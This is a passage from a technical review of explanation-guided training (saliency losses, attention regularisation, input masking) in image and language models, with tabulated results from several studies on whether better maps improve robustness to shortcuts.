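K measures how precise the relevant feature is. With K = 10, the model gives the relevant feature a weight of 0.5 when there are 10 irrelevant features, but only 0.01 when there are 990, because the noise in the irrelevant features averages out over so many of them. Searching for the most harmful perturbation is a stronger alternative, but it also becomes harder as the number of pixels grows. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining perturbations with a gradient penalty.

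### Earlier results on X-rays and visual questions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had already found that better maps and better predictions often don't go together. In one task, networks detected enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In the training set, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection, and in the test set 90% came from the other. A second task linked pneumonia to the direction of the X-ray in the same way. The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the masks for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas.

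They compared several methods, four of which appear below with ordinary training. AUROC measures the predictions, with 0.5 for guessing, and IoU measures how well the gradient maps match the masks:

| Training | Heart AUROC | Heart IoU | Pneumonia AUROC | Pneumonia IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
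| Same internal activity with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty on the score difference | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, the method with the best maps predicted no better than guessing, and the method with the best predictions had slightly worse maps than ordinary training. Shuffling the pixels outside the mask improved predictions on both tasks without improving the maps. Methods with better maps did predict better on simple artificial images with planted squares, which suggests that such tests can be too encouraging.

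Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn patterns inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. That would explain why networks that never saw an intact background still had saliency there.

Editing the training images lowered performance when there was no shortcut to remove. With pneumonia unrelated to the direction of the X-ray, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.76, but training on shuffled images reached only 0.50. The networks trained on shuffled images never saw an unedited one. Dembinsky and colleagues added edited copies to the originals, which is probably safer.

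VisFIS gives a more favourable picture of losses on the map. Ying and colleagues tested each part separately on computer-generated scenes, in which the software knows exactly which objects a question depends on. Accuracy below is on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training. Agreement is the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the reference scores:

| Training | Accuracy | Agreement |
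|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Penalty on saliency in irrelevant regions | 38.9% | 0.29 |
| Cosine similarity | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Irrelevant regions hidden | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Full VisFIS | 43.8% | 0.23 |

Cosine similarity gave the largest gain of any single part, 4.8 points, but improved accuracy only slightly in the clothing experiment. The better reference scores may be one reason for the difference. Hiding irrelevant regions gave a gain of 4.1 points, but hiding random ones gave 2.3, so more than half of that improvement needed no annotations. The full method was the most accurate, although it agreed less with the reference than ordinary training did.

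Ying and colleagues also analysed 4 million predictions. When an explanation was faithful, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time if the explanation was also highly plausible and about 12.5% of the time if it was very implausible. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it supports the idea that plausibility is informative when the map describes the model correctly.

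They found that tests with only the important regions visible are a poor substitute for a test with shifted data. Across models, accuracy on these tests had a correlation of only 0.33 with accuracy on the shifted questions, compared with 0.86 for ordinary accuracy on unshifted questions.

### Language models

Text classifiers provide some of the clearest evidence that training can change only the explanation. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to judge short film reviews, with a loss that pulled its top-layer attention towards the words people had marked. They then checked the model with ALTI and DecompX, two methods that trace the influence of each word through all the layers. Agreement is an AUC score out of 100:

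| Training | Agreement, attention | Agreement, ALTI | Agreement, DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Strict loss on attention through all layers | 63.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Adding a loss on top-layer attention more than doubled attention's agreement with the human annotations but barely changed the agreement for DecompX. Only the top layer's attention came to resemble the annotations, so the model could keep using other words in the layers below. Its average F1 on other film reviews still rose, largely because fewer training runs went badly.

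For the last row, Ferreira and colleagues forced a stricter loss to stay low across all the layers. The other two methods now also showed much more reliance on the marked words, but the model became less accurate on both sets of reviews. This is a problem for the whole approach because it suggests that the words people mark may not be enough to classify a review well.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models on 14 tasks, using binary masks as targets for their attention. Average performance improved on only six to eight tasks, depending on the model. The most encouraging result was a 14% relative rise in BERT's F1 when recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data. On familiar topics the gain was 1%, and the other three models showed no consistent benefit on either version of the task.

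Plausibility and faithfulness also seem largely unrelated in language models that were not trained to match human marks. *ICE* (2026) compared the two for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model.

Input editing has had less success with text. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) tested it on models that use pathology reports to identify where a cancer started. The study supplemented a training set of 128,649 full reports with 99,125 passages that people had marked as evidence. The passages brought no consistent improvement, and adding more full reports worked better. The study measured general performance, not resistance to a known shortcut, so the passages might still help models resist one.

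### When losses on the map do work

The strongest evidence for saliency losses comes from *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), which addresses the weakness of gradients. Its method, R4, varies the irrelevant features within a small range and penalises the largest gradient it can find. The penalty would then also apply to a watermark with the contribution 3w² − 2w³, as long as the range includes values where the slope is clearly above 0.

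The table gives accuracy in percent on the group of examples that each model handles worst. It uses the version of R4 that searches for the largest gradient step by step:

| Data | Ordinary training | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a planted shortcut | 22.4 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Film reviews with a planted shortcut | 0.1 | 64.7 | 83.0 |
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
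| Plants | 52.5 | 64.8 | 79.2 |

Both penalties clearly changed what the models relied on, even on real photographs. The simple penalty's results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 points on film reviews and plants. On skin lesions, the simple penalty also lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%, while R4 raised it to 85.7%.

At least two differences could explain why these gains are much larger than those in the clothing experiment. Ghitu and colleagues penalise the gradients themselves, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues normalise the map first, and a network can improve a normalised map just by becoming more sensitive to the object. Dembinsky and colleagues' outside penalty was also up to 100 times smaller than the classification loss. They report that larger weights had little further effect on the maps, but those weights might still have changed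 the predictions.

Other recent results are mixed. *Machine Learning from Explanations* planted misleading features in its training data and found that its method of using explanations had the best accuracy on clean test data at every sample size. Piland and colleagues tried three ways of training on both classes' maps instead of only the correct class's map. Their best methods raised AUROC from 0.602 to 0.651 for detecting synthetic faces from mostly unfamiliar generators. For detecting fake or abnormal irises of an unfamiliar type, the best result was 0.790 and the baseline's was 0.786, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. On chest X-rays, all three methods did slightly worse than the baseline. The baseline was also trained on human saliency maps, so these figures only compare one kind of guidance with another.

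Dembinsky and colleagues accept that saliency losses can be useful when the target reflects what determines the label, and give the physically derived crack-tip targets as an example. The exact reference scores in Ying and colleagues' computer-generated scenes probably meet this condition too. Even a rough box can be good enough if it separates the object from the shortcut, as it did in the Waterbirds experiment. But even with a good target, training can improve the map without changing what the model relies on. The crack-tip result is more convincing because the maps also became more faithful in a deletion test, which the training didn't directly optimise.
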